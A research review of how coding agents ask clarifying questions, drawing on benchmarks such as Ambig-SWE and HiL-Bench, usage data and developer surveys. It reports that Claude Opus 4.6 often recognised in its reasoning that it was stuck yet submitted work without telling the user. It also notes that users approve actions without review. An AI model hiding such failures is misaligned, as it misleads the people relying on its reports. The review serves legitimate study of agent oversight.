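Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents notice missing details, ask useful questions and do better with the answers. They started from 500 reports of problems in real open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. A language model shortened the reports, cutting details such as error messages and code snippets. Six models then tried to fix the problems in three conditions:

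- **Full:** the agent got the original report.
- **Hidden:** it got the shortened report and could not ask anything.
- **Interaction:** it got the shortened report and had to question a simulated user, who had the original report and knew which files needed changing.

All six models fixed significantly more problems when they could ask questions, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many problems as it did with the original reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1.

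Agents did not always use the answers they got. Qwen 3 Coder asked the most questions, 6.0 per problem compared with 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, but obtained only slightly more information. It sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked about what they could not find.

In a separate test, the agents received a mix of original and shortened reports and could choose whether to ask questions. The instructions either mentioned this option or stressed that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

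| Model | Shortened report, mild prompt | Original report, mild prompt | Shortened report, strong prompt | Original report, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

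Only Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished the two kinds of report well with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked unless it had to. The researchers counted only questions from the first three turns, so they would have missed any asked later.

The removed details were often facts about a bug, such as its error message, which the person who reported it would know. A missing preference, like the 30-day delay, may be harder for an agent to notice and for a person to answer questions about. Some models may also have seen these well-known problems in training. Qwen sometimes filled in missing details from what it already knew, which would make asking look less useful than it is.

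### Gaps that appear during the work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. For the software tasks, the researchers avoided the benchmark that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had used, because models had memorised many of its problems. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, two contradictory instructions, or a request to handle part of a version number "appropriately". A simulated user supplied the missing information if the agent asked about a gap, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The researchers could therefore measure whether the agent asked about the right things. The table gives the results for the software tasks, with three attempts at each.

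| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The drop in solved tasks is so steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it resolved each of four gaps 35% of the time, independently, it would resolve all four in 1.5% of attempts. Newer models may do better, since models can be trained to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions about real gaps and penalised irrelevant ones. It then found more of the gaps, and more of its questions were relevant. Training on either database or software tasks also helped with the other.

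In 45% of what the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work without telling the user. A note in the final report would at least have shown the user where to look.

Agents can't raise every doubt at the start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A plan written before any exploration would probably miss most of the gaps too. But if an agent waits to ask, the answer may overturn work it has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), agents attempted workplace tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash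 never asked.

*CONTRA* (2026) chooses questions for coding agents by generating programs under the alternative answers to a question and checking whether the programs behave differently. This test would rule out asking what to name a variable, but not whether to keep customer data for 30 days. *CONTRA* identified the key questions better than the comparison methods for agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

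### Identifying the task before starting it

An agent that asks good questions still has to decide when it knows enough to begin. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, treat this decision as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions without seeing the whole situation. The hidden part is the task the user has in mind and how far they have worked it out. The agent sees only the conversation, and at each turn it either replies or commits to starting work.

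After each turn, the researchers had the agent rank 15 possible tasks, only one of which was right, to track what it believed. The agent ranked them in a separate conversation so that the list could not influence its questions. The coding tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands. When a simulated user started with a vague request, 14 models ranked the right task first an average of 32% of the time when they committed to a task. Guessing would give 7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 61%. GPT-5.4 committed after about two turns and was right 25% of the time. These figures may understate what the models can do, because the researchers turned off their reasoning or used its lowest setting.

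The study compared models with people only on shopping tasks. Fifty people, each helping a simulated shopper, identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models worked from the people's conversations instead of their own, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. This suggests that people did better because they got more useful information from the shoppers, though the comparison covered only five products.

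### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Overall, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

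People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approved actions in advance more often. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic attributes these changes to experienced users no longer checking each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

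About half of the agent's stops were to find out what the user wanted. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. In many of the others, it asked for test results, passwords or other access. Of the users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

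Independent data differ from Anthropic's on how often the agent asks questions compared with how often users interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Part of the difference from Anthropic's data may be that *SWE-chat* seems to count uses of Claude Code's built-in question tool, which would miss questions in its ordinary replies. The developers in the sample are also early adopters working on public projects.

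In the logs, people seem to use plans to make corrections. The agent's last action was presenting a finished plan in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although presenting one makes up only 0.1% of all its actions.

None of these counts show whether the agent asked about the right things, because a question about customer data counts the same as one about a variable name. Session logs also don't record what the agent failed to ask. *HiL-Bench* could list the missed questions only because its designers had created the gaps. If complex tasks have four times as many gaps as simple ones, an agent that asks twice as often on the complex ones covers a smaller share of their gaps. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

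The counts also don't show that people's corrections improved. Fewer interruptions could mean that the agent is guessing better or that its user has stopped watching. To find out whether the agent's questions help, researchers would have to vary them at random, then check which decisions people corrected and whether the finished program did what they wanted.

### Reading before approving

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 57% wanted coding agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

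But developers don't always look closely at what an agent shows them. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running certain commands, without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to approve everything. These findings concern permission requests, and neither study tested whether people may also give a real question little thought when it arrives among dozens of routine ones.

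*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with plans. Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, added features to a website for managing academic conferences. With an assistant called Aporia, they answered yes-or-no design questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Aporia kept their decisions in an editable list and wrote tests for each one. With Claude Code, they worked mainly from a written plan. Both assistants used the same underlying model. Participants decided for themselves how the features should behave, rather than just conveying an assigned preference.

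Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules their program followed. With Aporia, 4.7% of these descriptions contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said its questions raised points they had not considered. While filling in the questionnaire, one person realised they had been "not careful enough to approve the plan".

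Being asked a question didn't always make people think carefully either. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some, and four found some of them irrelevant. The study is good evidence that people understood their programs better with Aporia, but it can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the list and the tests. The analysis also appears to treat each person's descriptions of several rules as independent. The study didn't measure whether people's answers addressed what the agent was most unsure about.

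### The cost of an interruption

No 2026 study appears to measure how much time working programmers lose to an agent's questions, and the usage data from Anthropic and *SWE-chat* don't show how often people ignore these questions. The nearest evidence comes from earlier research on other on-screen interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes when fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes when working on a system's architecture or security.

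If a wrong guess leads to two hours of rework, a question that takes up 15 minutes of a developer's time is worth asking when the guess has more than a one-in-eight chance of being wrong. If the question takes up an hour, the chance has to be above one in two. A developer who has turned to other demanding work while the agent runs is more likely to lose the hour. Someone who is already watching the agent may lose only the time it takes to answer.

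An agent that works without asking questions can be disruptive too. The same paper cites a study of 17 developers that found that interrupting oneself can do more harm than being interrupted by someone else. A developer who doesn't trust an agent to ask may keep breaking off to check on it.
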